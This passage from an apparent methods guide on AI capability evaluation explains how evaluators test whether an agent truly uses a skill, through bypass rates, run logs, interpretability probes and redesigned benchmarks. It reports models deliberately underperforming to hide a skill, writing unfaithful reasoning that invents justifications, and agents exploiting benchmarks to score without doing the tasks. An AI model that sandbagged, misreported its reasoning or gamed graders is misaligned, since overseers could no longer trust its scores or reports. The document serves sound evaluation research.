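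A high score doesn't establish that the solver needs the skill either. Suppose the sales agent forecasts badly, and then forecasts well once the evaluators give it a correct regression equation. The equation evidently helps, and the agent had not reliably been producing one. But supplying the equation also bypasses the skill, since the agent no longer has to fit anything. The agent could also have got the equation from a forecasting function, so its forecast may depend on the result of a regression without depending on its own skill at fitting one.

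Giving the agent a correct equation also reveals little if it already forecasts well, as the suspected agent does. Its forecasts can barely improve, whether it fits its own regressions or adds up receipts.

An agent given an incorrect equation has plenty of room to do worse, which could make this test more informative, but it may do worse only because it relies on the prompt. An agent that would have carried last December's total forward might use the official-looking equation instead, and fail because the equation is wrong.

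CADET contains signs of this effect. In a task about counting the notes on a musical score, models lost 4 to 16 percent of their successes when they were given all but one of the perception answers. They lost 27 to 73 percent when that answer was replaced with an incorrect one. The models could mostly manage without the answer, so the false information must have caused much of the larger loss.

*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) measured how a wrong answer in the conversation affects accuracy when the evidence stays the same. The researchers gave four open-weight models passages that contained the correct answer to a question. In some conditions, the conversation also included a wrong answer that the same model had given earlier, when it had no passages. When the wrong answer appeared as the assistant's own confident statement, Nemotron's accuracy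 fell by 16 points. When the user insisted that the wrong answer was right, Nemotron's accuracy fell by 33 points and gpt-oss's by 13.

The passages were identical with and without the wrong answer, so missing evidence can't explain the drop. The models also didn't always adopt the wrong answer. When the user's insistence led gpt-oss to abandon a correct answer, it declined to answer more often than it repeated the wrong one.

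Agents can also rely too much on tools. In one case in *AgentAbstain* (2026), none of eleven models detected that the evidence they had was spatially impossible. One of them, Gemini 3 Flash, relied on the approval of a checking tool that did not test for spatial impossibility.

Evaluators can test for misplaced trust by presenting the same wrong equation in different ways, for example as a trainee's unchecked draft in one run and as the finance department's confirmed figures in another. If the agent forecasts well with the draft but badly with the confirmed figures, it can forecast without being given a correct equation, and it failed because it trusted the wrong one. Evaluators can't tell from this test whether the agent runs its own regression when it forecasts well.

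Evaluators have to test both withholding and supplying information to distinguish the need for a result from the need for a skill. The table shows what to expect in three cases, assuming the solver can do the rest of the task and treats the information it is given as correct.

| Test | Only fitting a regression will do | An equation is needed, but a function can provide it | No equation is needed |
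|---|---|---|---|
| Give the agent a wrong equation | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Remove the function and the data for a regression, but leave last December's total and the growth rate | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Do the same, but supply a correct equation | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Give the full folder and tools to a solver that can't fit regressions | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Giving the solver the wrong equation doesn't distinguish between the three cases. The second test shows whether the forecast needs an equation, and the third checks that any failure in the second came from the missing equation rather than another effect of the change. Only the fourth test shows whether the solver needs the skill, so evaluators still need solvers that lack it.

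The N-Score becomes more useful with such solvers. Suppose a solver that can't fit regressions passes 4 percent of the time when it receives every other result it needs, such as the cleaned records, and 80 percent of the time when it also receives the regression equation. The N-Score is then (0.80 − 0.04) / 0.80, or 0.95. The 4 percent is the bypass rate in this arrangement, and the 80 percent shows that the solver usually fails because it lacks the equation, not because it is bad at other parts of the task.

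But supplying the other results changes the task. They may contain hints about the missing equation, which would raise the bypass rate. They may also lower the rate, because a solver that receives a cleaned table may try to fit a regression and never think of adding up last December's receipts. So evaluators also need the same solver's pass rate on the ordinary task, with nothing supplied.

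## Evidence from the run that the skill was used

Evaluators can often check how the agent made a forecast instead of asking whether the forecast requires regression. The software that runs an agent usually logs its instructions, written reasoning, programs and tool calls. If the log contains the agent's own working regression, evaluators don't need to show that the forecast requires one, as in the earlier case of the agent that could have fallen back on the receipts.

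The earlier calculation shows how much a log can change. With a bypass rate of 40 percent, a good forecast followed by failed exercises left a 17 percent chance that the agent had the skill. Now suppose the log of the forecast contains a correct regression. Skilled agents leave one in 60 percent of their successful runs, and unskilled agents in 1 percent of theirs, perhaps by copying code that the evaluators overlooked. Then

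odds = (0.8 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.01) × (0.10 / 0.95) ≈ 12.6

and the probability of the skill rises to 93 percent, although the task is as easy to bypass as before. If the log contains no regression, the probability falls to 8 percent.

Because a skill has to be reliable, evaluators should look for additional correct regressions in the agent's runs on other shops and check that they are about as hard as the ones in the exercises.

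### From a claim to a tested result

Logs offer evidence of different strengths.

| What the evaluators find | In the sales forecast | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| The agent says it did the subtask | Its report mentions a regression | Whether it fitted one |
| A correct intermediate product appears | An equation in the agent's files fits the shop's records | Where the equation came from |
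| The agent made the product during the run | The log shows the agent's own code computing the equation from the records | Whether the forecast came from the equation |
| Changing the product changes the final result | An altered equation leads to a matching change in the forecast | Whether the agent made the original equation or copied it |

The agent's own statement that it used the skill is the weakest evidence, since models confidently describe even images that nobody gave them. Evaluators can check an equation the agent reports by fitting their own regression to the same records, but a match shows only that the equation is correct, not how the agent got it.

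An agent that fits a regression, ignores it and submits last December's total as its forecast has still shown that it can fit a regression. Evaluators who suspect a hidden skill therefore mainly need to know whether the agent fitted the regression. Whether the forecast depended on the regression matters only if they want to explain the forecast.

Evaluators have to trace a product through the log to find out where it came from. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao et al., 2026) automates this for agents that do work such as issuing refunds and updating records. Its "Evidence Ledger" records which tool call supplied each fact and what the fact is about. An agent that looks up one $49.99 charge has not established the amount of another charge, even if that is also $49.99. For the sales agent, the evaluators would trace each number in the equation to code the agent wrote and ran on this shop's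 records. They would also read the code, because it might just print numbers the agent remembered from a published analysis.

Even a complete trace doesn't show what the agent relied on. Lin and colleagues took 43 tasks and made one decisive record unavailable in each. The three agents tested then took the action 37 to 45 percentage points less often, but they still acted in 66 runs, about half of the total. In 65 of those 66, they had called the tool that should have supplied the record. An evaluator who saw that call in a log could easily assume that the agent had based its action on the result.

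A better test changes the product and lets the run continue. In *Bridge Evidence* (2026), researchers do this with search agents by deleting one of the ten documents a search returned, keeping the rest of the log up to that point, and replaying the run from there. With the sales agent, evaluators could pause the run after the regression and alter the equation to predict £56,000 instead of £50,000. If the agent then submits about £56,000, its forecast came from the equation. If it still submits £50,000, it may have ignored the equation, used the receipts as a backup, or noticed the change and fitted the regression again. Refitting would appear in the log and would be further evidence of the skill.

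*Bridge Evidence* deletes a document and attributes everything the agent then does differently to the deletion. This is safe only if the agent would otherwise have repeated itself exactly, and models often vary between runs. Evaluators should therefore also resume the unaltered run several times to see how much the forecast varies without the deletion.

### A film recap made without watching the film

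*AgenticVBench* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 100 video-editing tasks. In 36 of them, the agent has to turn a long video into a short one that suits a client's brief. The researchers see the main challenge as deciding what to keep, discard and rearrange. Yet in the highest-scoring run on these tasks, the agent never looked at the long video.

The agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had to make a 60-second recap of *KNEAD*, a short comedy about a 1950s housewife and alien possession. It wrote a narration from the brief and used a text-to-speech program to read it aloud. It generated background music from three pure tones, cut four clips from the film at fixed times, such as one minute and three minutes in, and added a title. The run took 21 tool calls and eight minutes, and cost about $0.20.

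The agent extracted still frames from the film but never opened them. In its software, images reach the model only when the agent opens the file, so the model received none of them. An evaluator who searched the log only for the command that extracts frames would have wrongly concluded that the agent had inspected the footage. This log is stronger evidence that a skill was not used than logs usually are that one was, because the model could not have used images it never received.

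The score came from a checklist of about 30 yes-or-no items. A program checked the format, including the length, and human graders judged the pictures, story and sound. The agent evidently satisfied enough items to beat every other run without watching anything. But agents' scores were low in general. The best combination of model and software averaged 0.30 on these tasks, while human editors scored 0.95. When Cao and colleagues gave agents an editor's notes on every scene of *KNEAD*, scores on that task rose by 23 percentage points. So an agent probably can't match a human editor without watching the film.

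In a different task, Claude Opus 4.7 had to repair a Formula 1 broadcast in which two stretches of footage had changed places. It transcribed the commentary, enlarged the on-screen leaderboard and opened the enlarged images. It found that the lap counter and the drivers' positions jumped impossibly, and it moved the footage at exactly those points. The log is good evidence that the agent used what it saw, because it connects the images the agent opened to the edit it made.

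### Reading logs on a large scale

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should routinely examine logs like these, because they can't tell from a pass or fail how the agent got there. In one of their examples, an agent "reproduced" a figure from a scientific paper by reading text files instead of running the paper's scripts, as the task required.

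The logs of failed component tests matter just as much, since a failure may have nothing to do with the skill. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case where researchers raised scores on a cybersecurity test by 10 percent just by installing missing Python packages. They found a larger problem in τ-Bench Airline, where an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer, and judged 25 of its 50 tasks to be flawed. Nine had expected answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Without these tasks, the share of tasks that a model completed in all five attempts rose from 20.8 to 40.0 percent, averaged across 13 models.

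Those figures imply that the models completed only about 1.6 percent of the flawed tasks in all five attempts. The researchers began by looking for tasks that agents almost always failed, so excluding the tasks they flagated would raise the average even if some were sound. However, a team at Amazon had already reviewed the same tasks and flagged 20 of those 25. Anyone who treated failures on these tasks as signs of a missing or hidden skill would usually have been wrong.

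Reading every log by hand takes too long, so evaluators often use another model as a judge. When Kirgis and colleagues compared two such judges with their own review, GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 flawed tasks but also flagged 12 of the 25 sound ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 and flagged 9. If evaluators used a judge with GPT-5's error rates to look for regressions in the logs of many agents, and one log in ten contained a regression, only about 18 percent of the flagged logs would contain one. The researchers recommend checking a sample of a judge's labels by hand. Evaluators can also check for regressions by running the code.

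*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested how well a model's ability can be inferred from logs of its successful runs. The researchers chose questions that the three best models of the previous half-year had all answered correctly. They kept only the newer models' correct answers, so that ability could not be inferred from scores. A judge model compared these answers in pairs, along with answers from older models of known ability. The researchers used the comparisons to predict how well each new model would do on harder questions.

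Across 16 models and four subjects, the average squared error of these predictions was 0.26, compared with 1.37 when the researchers assumed that each new model was as able as the average older one. The improvement was statistically significant in coding and cybersecurity, but not in science or mathematics. Hiding the models' written reasoning more than tripled the error in coding, cybersecurity and science. Hiding the tool calls roughly quadrupled it in cybersecurity but made no difference in coding.

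The judge was estimating general ability, so its verdict that the sales agent is a strong model would be only indirect evidence that the agent can fit regressions. The method also failed in early 2025, when judges that had only older models for comparison underestimated the first reasoning models in mathematics. The average squared error was 6.20 for those five models and 0.24 for three conventional ones. Evaluators who suspect the newest model of hiding a skill may face the same problem.

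### Unreliable explanations and silent work

A log includes the model's written reasoning, which may not describe how the model reached its answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) recounts a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic slipped hints about the answers into test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. In a further experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints suggested, and the models often invented justifications for those answers. A sales agent might similarly find a leaked forecast and write up a regression that seems to produce it.

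A model's account can omit a hint without being false, though. Exame also describes 2026 work by Zaman and Srivastava, which showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures.

Estimates of faithfulness vary widely between models too. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a study by Young that found rates from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across 12 open-weight models. It also cites an experiment that corrupted individual steps of the written reasoning. Steps beyond 70 to 85 percent of the way through had no influence on the answer. If the sales agent writes out a regression near the end of its reasoning, it may already have settled on a forecast.

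Unfaithful reasoning can still demonstrate a skill. Suppose the agent copies a leaked forecast and then justifies it with a regression that the evaluators can reproduce from the records. It has misdescribed where its forecast came from, but it has shown that it can fit a regression. Bad work in a log is weaker evidence about the agent's skill, because a model may be making mistakes on purpose. Cedar did this in the auditing game, and its transcripts did not reveal it.

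A model can also do part of a task without writing anything down. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes tests of 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks, in which the models could not write any reasoning before they answered. According to PulseAugur's *Frontier AI models show rapid growth in internal reasoning capabilities*, GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of just over three minutes of human work, and time horizons have doubled every year for six years. The human times behind such figures can be uncertain. For an earlier measurement on mathematics problems, Redwood Research had Claude Opus 4.5 estimate how long the problems would take a person.

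Three minutes of silent work is enough to notice that December's sales are always 1.6 times November's and to multiply by 1.6. Fitting a regression to thousands of receipts by hand would take a person many hours, so if the log contains no code or calculation for one, the agent almost certainly didn't fit one. The absence of a small step, such as choosing which promotion matters, is much weaker evidence that the agent skipped it. Logs may also become less useful, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

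### Evidence from inside the model

Evaluators with access to a model's internals can sometimes test for a step that the model did not write down. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) did this with two-hop prompts of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". When X is Lyon, the unwritten step is "France".

The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. Language models process text in layers, and at each layer they hold a long list of numbers, the internal state, for each token. From layer 12 onwards, a simple classifier could identify the country from the state at the prompt's last token with 92 to 100 percent accuracy. This accuracy does not show that the model was using the country there, because when Merin replaced the entire state at that token with the state from a prompt about a city in another country, the answer stayed the same through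 layer 20.

The result was different at the city's name. Merin replaced only the part of the state there that represented the country, so that in a prompt about Lyon it might represent Japan instead of France. The model then named the other country's capital in 79 percent of 1,038 tests. Replacing the whole state at that point had the same effect in 85 percent, while replacing a random part, or the part that represented the city's name, had almost no effect. So the model had worked out the country and was using it to find the capital. This test is like altering the sales agent's equation and watching the forecast, except that it changes the model's internal state.

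A classifier can also miss information that is present. Merin tested whether a digit from a word problem was still represented at the end of the prompt. An ordinary classifier identified the digit 12 to 27 percent of the time, where guessing would score 10 percent. Comparing prompts that differed only in that digit gave average accuracies of 79 to 88 percent in three of the four models. Evaluators therefore can't conclude that a model never computed an intermediate result just because a classifier fails to find it.

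*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) gives an example with a longer chain. The researchers showed a model the Canadian flag and asked which administrative division contains that country's capital. When they altered the parts of its internal state related to the country, its answer changed from "Ottawa, Ontario" to "Athens, Attica", so both the city and the region matched the new country. The same kind of change failed on a question about the capital's airport code.

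A clear result is harder to get when the internal signal is weak. Merin gave another small model, Ouro-1.4B, word problems that required adding two numbers and subtracting a third. The sum of the first two was detectable inside the model. But replacing it changed the answer in only about 4 percent of cases, compared with 0.3 percent for a random replacement, so it is unclear whether the model used the sum.

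Long agent runs also make these tests harder, because the tests compare internal states from closely matched runs. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes an attempt to create such a pair by removing one action from a web agent's options. At the next step, the original and altered runs chose the same action only 28 percent of the time, and they had already reached substantially different pages, so swapping their internal states would not have been a meaningful test. The sales agent's run may be just as hard to match, and outside evaluators rarely have access to a leading model's internals, so they will usually learn more by rerunning the agent's code.

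## Designing a composite that depends on the skill

Evaluators who write their own version of the sales task can remove known ways around the skill before the agent starts, instead of working out afterwards which one it used.

Task designers can have a program invent a new shop for each run, so that nobody has published an analysis of it. If the program also picks the effects of prices and promotions at random, no fixed rule, such as multiplying November's sales by 1.6, will work for every shop.

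They can also make the forecast depend on values the agent would normally get from a regression. For example, they might ask about a week whose price and promotion never occurred together in the records, so that the agent needs the separate effect of each. These values must be hard to guess. Suppose a £1 price rise reduces weekly sales by between 100 and 300, with every value in that range equally likely, and graders accept an estimate within 2 of the right one. A guess succeeds at most 2 percent of the time. If the agent must also estimate the effect of a promotion to the same standard, it will guess both correctly at most 0.04 percent of the time.

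Finally, they can fix the agent's tools, and grade these values as well as the forecast. Each measure leaves something open.

| Measure | Bypasses it closes | Bypasses it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Invent a new shop for each run | Remembered or published forecasts | Methods that work for any shop, and patterns in the program that invents them |
| Make the forecast need values that are hard to guess | Lucky guesses and rules of thumb | Other ways to get the values |
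| Fix the tools | Ready-made functions, web searches and helper models | Methods the agent can program for itself |
| Grade the values as well as the forecast | Good forecasts made without the values | Values copied from a leaked file |

Intermediate values need careful grading because the right name or number can appear without the right fact. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) examined 6,404 steps of multi-step questions to see whether the passages retrieved so far contained the fact each step needed. Searching the passages for the answer's text suggested that they did for 59.8 percent of steps, but a language model judging whether the passages answered the step put the figure at 49.1 percent. The sales agent should therefore submit each effect in a labelled field, so that graders don't have to search its log for a number. The instructions must also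 require these values, or capable agents will fail because of an unstated requirement, as they could on the earthquake task in SkillsBench.

### Building questions from single facts

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) made an early attempt to build a dependency into a large test, *MuSiQue*. They wanted questions that, unlike many in HotpotQA, a model could not answer from one paragraph. They took single-fact questions from five existing datasets and joined them when the answer to one appeared in the next. "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba) became "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" Other questions combined three or four facts.

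Joining two questions doesn't make the link between them necessary. If the supplied text mentions only one person who succeeded anybody, a model can answer without knowing who the first president was. The researchers therefore set two conditions, where M is a strong trained model, C is the supplied text, and q and a are the question and answer at each step:

M(qᵢ with aⱼ hidden; C) ≠ aᵢ for every link from step j to step i

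M(qᵢ; no text) ≠ aᵢ for every step i

Under the first condition, the model must fail to answer "Who succeeded ___?" from the text. Under the second, it must fail to answer from memory, though the researchers tested this only for the first question in each pair. Their filter rejected 73.5 percent of the candidate second questions.

They also supplied 20 paragraphs with each question, instead of HotpotQA's ten. They took the distractors from paragraphs that answer other questions in the collection, so a model could not identify the useful paragraphs by their style. The table gives F1 scores, which measure word overlap, as in the earlier HotpotQA results.

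| Solver | HotpotQA | MuSiQue without the filter | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that reads one paragraph | 64.8 | 59.2 | 32.0 |
| Model that sees only the question | 19.6 | – | 4.6 |
| People | 84.5 | – | 78.0 |

Most of the effect seems to come from the filter, although the comparison is imperfect because a model wrote the combined questions for the unfiltered version and people wrote them for the final one. Even so, 32.0 is nearly two thirds of the best model's score in the study (49.8), so a solver that could not link paragraphs evidently still earned some credit on many questions. When the researchers retrained the filtering models on the finished dataset and applied them to its validation questions, 21 percent of the second questions failed the test. Training on similar questions had made some bypasses possible again, as it had with HotpotQA.

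Part of the reason is that the researchers mainly wanted to give models an incentive to take every step. If a model gets each of k steps right with probability p, and can answer the last step on its own with probability r, working through the steps is more likely to succeed when r < pᵏ. With p = 0.9 and four steps, r only has to be below 0.66. A question that half of all unskilled solvers can answer without the earlier steps would meet that standard, but it would be useless for showing that the task depends on the skill.

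The same reasoning suggests checking how scores change as the chain gets longer. A solver that takes every step should do worse, while one that jumps to the last step should not. A model that Trivedi and colleagues built to work step by step scored 57.9, 47.9 and 28.1 on questions with two, three and four facts. Another, which answered in one go, scored around 42 at all three lengths. The flat score is a reason to check whether this model skipped steps, though it doesn't prove that it did.

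A stricter version of MuSiQue pairs each question with a copy whose text lacks the answer to one step. The solver gets credit only if it recognises which copy it can answer. The one-paragraph model's score fell from 35.7 to 2.3, while the best model's fell from 52.3 to 34.8. Evaluators could pair each sales folder with one in which the price never changed. No regression can estimate the effect of price from that second folder, so an agent that fits one should report the problem, while an agent that guesses or uses a rule of thumb will probably submit a number anyway.

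### MuSiQue with newer models

MuSiQue has held up better than its predecessor. *The Commercial Tax* (2026) calls it the hardest widely used test of its kind as of early 2026. In *LastingBench* (2025), four Qwen models answered 7 to 12 percent of MuSiQue questions exactly without seeing any paragraphs, compared with 26 to 28 percent of HotpotQA questions.

Stronger models may have memorized more. *LastingBench* also reports a score of 41 percent on HotpotQA without the paragraphs among leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. A newer model may therefore not need to read the paragraphs to answer a question that required reading for the solvers of 2021.

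However, a model that answers correctly without the paragraphs may still have linked facts. It may have recalled that Sam Nujoma was Namibia's first president and who succeeded him, then combined the two. In that case, the question may still require linking facts, but it no longer requires finding them in a text.

Longer chains also remain harder for at least one newer system. *Hi-Q* (2026) describes a system that searches for evidence and splits questions it can't answer directly into smaller ones. Its F1 scores on MuSiQue were 64.3, 55.2 and 39.2 for questions that require two, three and four facts. A solver that takes every step should show a decline like this, though longer questions may be harder for other reasons too.

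Newer tests use current models to screen for remembered answers. For *RECON* (2026), a test of agents' memory over long documents, three models attempted 1,604 questions without the documents, and the researchers removed the 190 that at least two models answered correctly. This filter is lenient for showing that a task depends on a skill, because it keeps questions that only one model can answer. It also keeps questions the models could have guessed, because they were told to abstain unless they were confident. Evaluators should ask models for their best guess and repeat the screening whenever they test a stronger model.

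### Looking for steps that a solver can skip

MuSiQue's filter tests one link at a time, so it can miss a solution that skips a step. One of its questions is "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" The intended steps go from Giles to Belfast, then to Northern Ireland, then to the pound sterling. The filter checks whether a model can name the currency without knowing the region, but a solver that has reached Belfast can name the currency without identifying the region.

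A check from QuestBench would probably catch this. QuestBench is a set of 256 difficult search questions written by students at Peking University, mostly in the humanities and social sciences. *Teaching AI Through Benchmark Construction* (2026), which introduces it, has the students check each question for three faults:

- a web page already gives the answer by the same reasoning;
- a single clue, such as a book's ISBN, identifies the answer;
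- a solver can skip the intermediate steps.

The students test for the third fault by checking whether the clues from the beginning and end of the chain together give the answer without the middle. In the sales task, the beginning is the shop's records and the end is a figure for December, which together suggest adding up last December's receipts.

Other students then try at least three differently worded searches to find a direct route to the answer. This check is useful but limited, because the 13 AI systems tested on QuestBench averaged between 14 and 62 tool calls per question, and an agent that searches that much may find a route the reviewers missed. Low scores don't show that the steps are necessary either, because a question can be hard for other reasons.

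### Asking whether one skill depends on another

The QuestBench reviewers try to bypass a step, whereas evaluators often just ask someone whether the step is necessary. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CaSKG*, ask a language model. Their aim is to give an agent the right skill documents from a large library, including documents that prepare for or follow the obvious one. For a pair of skills, the model reads the descriptions and answers three kinds of question:

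- removal: would the second skill suffer if the first were unavailable?
- substitution: would it suffer if a dissimilar skill replaced the first?
- order: would the work stop making sense if the two changed places?

Each answer is a score e from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5 counts as support for the dependency and a lower one counts against it, with weight 2|e − 0.5|. The reliability of the dependency is then

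c = (1 + supporting weight) / (2 + total weight)

Scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 have weights of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, so c = 2.4 / 3.6, or 0.67. This number summarises the model's scores and does not estimate how often agents fail without the first skill.

Showing that a task depends on a skill requires ruling out a bypass, which is the best available substitute for that skill. The substitution question tests a dissimilar skill instead. A model asked about the sales task might conclude that forecasting depends on regression because removing regression sounds harmful and resizing photographs would not replace it. Neither reason rules out a bypass such as adding up receipts. The questions also leave out the solver's tools, its budget and the pass mark, which can all change the answer.

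The evidence that CaSKG's judgements are correct is indirect. With MiniMax-M2.7, agents completed 103 of 140 simulated household tasks (73.57 percent) when the system selected relations using these judgements, and 100 (71.43 percent) when it used every candidate relation. Chance could easily explain that difference. The whole system did beat an earlier one in all 12 comparisons, so the judgements may be useful for finding documents. But Li, Chen and colleagues did not test individual dependencies by removing a skill from agents and counting their failures.

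Experts have an advantage over a model that reads short descriptions, because they know how people get round a step in practice. A shopkeeper, for example, would immediately think of last December. But experts can also be wrong about what a task requires, as Whelan was about his first hierarchy of chemistry skills. Opinions from either source are easy to collect, so they are a good way to choose which dependencies to test. They are more useful when they count against a dependency, because evaluators can try a suggested way round the step the same day.

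### Automated searches for unintended solutions

Software can now search for bypasses on a scale that reviewers can't match. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to score as highly as possible on a benchmark without doing its tasks. Across ten popular agent benchmarks, BenchJack found 219 flaws and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving a single task.

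This kind of exploit avoids every skill in the composite, so the bypass rate may be close to 100 percent for a solver that finds it. BenchJack doesn't measure how many solvers would find the exploit, or how many of those would use it.

The researchers also had an agent repair each benchmark, then ran BenchJack again. The original exploits almost always stopped working, but BenchJack often found new ones. Only four of the repairs cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. After up to three rounds of repair, that share was below 10 percent on these four benchmarks and zero on two of them. The benchmarks where repair was less effective had deeper faults, such as running the agent and the grader in the same place. Evaluators should search again after closing a bypass, and they should separate the grader from the agent from the start.

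Auto Benchmark Audit looks for a wider range of faults. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used it to examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported at least one major problem in 25.7 percent of the tasks. The share ranged from 13.2 percent in mathematics to 42.2 percent in safety and alignment. Some graders accepted plainly wrong answers, which raises the bypass rate, and others rejected valid answers, which makes capable solvers appear to lack a skill. Many of the other problems were unclear instructions or missing software.

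The researchers checked 56 of the major findings by hand and found 73 percent fully correct and 91 percent at least partly correct. The system also misses problems. The maintainers of the Terminal-Bench 2 benchmark had independently fixed faults that the researchers divided into 21 issues, and the audit fully identified 14 of them. An audit can refute a dependency claim by finding a working bypass, but if it finds none, there may still be a bypass that this auditor missed with this budget.

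### When the test stops resembling the job

Removing ways to bypass the skill makes a task less natural. One of MuSiQue's four-step questions asks when Napoleon occupied a certain city. To identify the city, the solver has to work out which woman introduced the Louis XVI style at court, who her mother was and where the mother died. Few people would need to ask that. The sales task also becomes less natural without last year's figures and forecasting software, since real shops usually have the figures and their owners can buy the software. That version may require regression, even though most shopkeepers can forecast well without it.

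How much a task's artificiality matters depends on what the evaluators want to conclude. If they suspect the agent of hiding a skill, an artificial task is enough, because an agent that passes a task that requires fitting a regression has shown that it can fit one. Artificiality matters far more when evaluators argue that a model is safe because it lacks a skill that some harmful project requires. That argument holds only if the real project requires the skill, since people carrying it out can use shortcuts that the evaluators removed from the test.

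An artificial task may demand extra skills, such as understanding odd instructions, so a solver that has the target skill can still fail. Evaluators can keep both a natural version, to see what the agent achieves, and a version that forces use of the skill, to test whether the agent has it.

### The sales forecast, redesigned and verified

The numbers in this example are invented. The evaluators first define the skill as writing code that finds the equation that best fits a set of records. Code that tries thousands of possible effects and keeps the best one counts, but calling a ready-made function does not. The exercises use the same definition and tools. The evaluators set ε, the highest bypass rate they will accept, at 5 percent. This is below the 8 percent at which the earlier calculation stopped favouring the conclusion that the agent had the skill.

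They then list the routes that avoid regression and close each one.

| Route without regression | How the new task closes it |
|---|---|
| Carry last December forward | The shop opened in January |
| Use a forecasting function | The agent has a code interpreter but no statistical software |
| Remember or look up an analysis | A program invents the shop just before the run, and the agent has no internet access |
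| Guess until right | The agent may submit once |
| Average similar weeks | The price and promotion in the December week never occurred together before |
| Find the answer in a file | The graders' files are on another machine |

The agent must submit the December forecast and the separate effects of price and promotion. Graders compare all three with the results of the evaluators' own regression on the same records. The agent has no earlier December to learn from, so the invented shop has no Christmas rush, and the instructions include this fact.

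Next, the evaluators ask forecasters, strong models and an automated auditor to try to pass the task without using regression. One forecaster notices that some pairs of weeks differ only in price, so subtracting one week's sales from the other's reveals the price effect. The evaluators change the program so that no such pairs occur, then repeat the search and find no new workarounds.

They also need to know that the task is possible. Solvers that can fit regressions pass in 80 of 100 runs.

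The evaluators then recruit 60 different solvers that cannot fit regressions and have no reason to hide the skill, and give each of them five new shops. All 300 runs fail. If the runs were independent, q would be below 1 percent, but a solver may well behave the same way in all five. The cautious course is to count each solver once:

(1 − q)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so q ≈ 4.9%

The same solvers pass in 228 of 300 runs, or 76 percent, when the evaluators give them the two effects. The solvers can therefore read the files and do the rest of the work, and they mostly failed because they lacked the effects.

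Of the 60 solvers, 20 are about as strong as the suspected agent in other respects. Counting only those 20 raises the limit to 14 percent, because the sample is smaller. An evaluator who thinks strong solvers are better at finding bypasses should use that figure, or test about 40 more solvers of that strength.

The final claim applies only on these terms:

- Solvers: agents like the 60 tested, and no stronger, that cannot write code to fit a regression.
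- Materials: the records of a newly invented shop with no earlier December, no Christmas rush and no two weeks that differ only in price.
- Tools: a code interpreter, without statistical software, internet access or helper models.
- Budget: one submission, with no feedback.
- Pass mark: a forecast within 2 percent of the evaluators' own, and both effects within 2 sales a week.
- Bypass rate: below 5 percent on average across such solvers, at 95 percent confidence, or below 14 percent if only the strongest 20 count.
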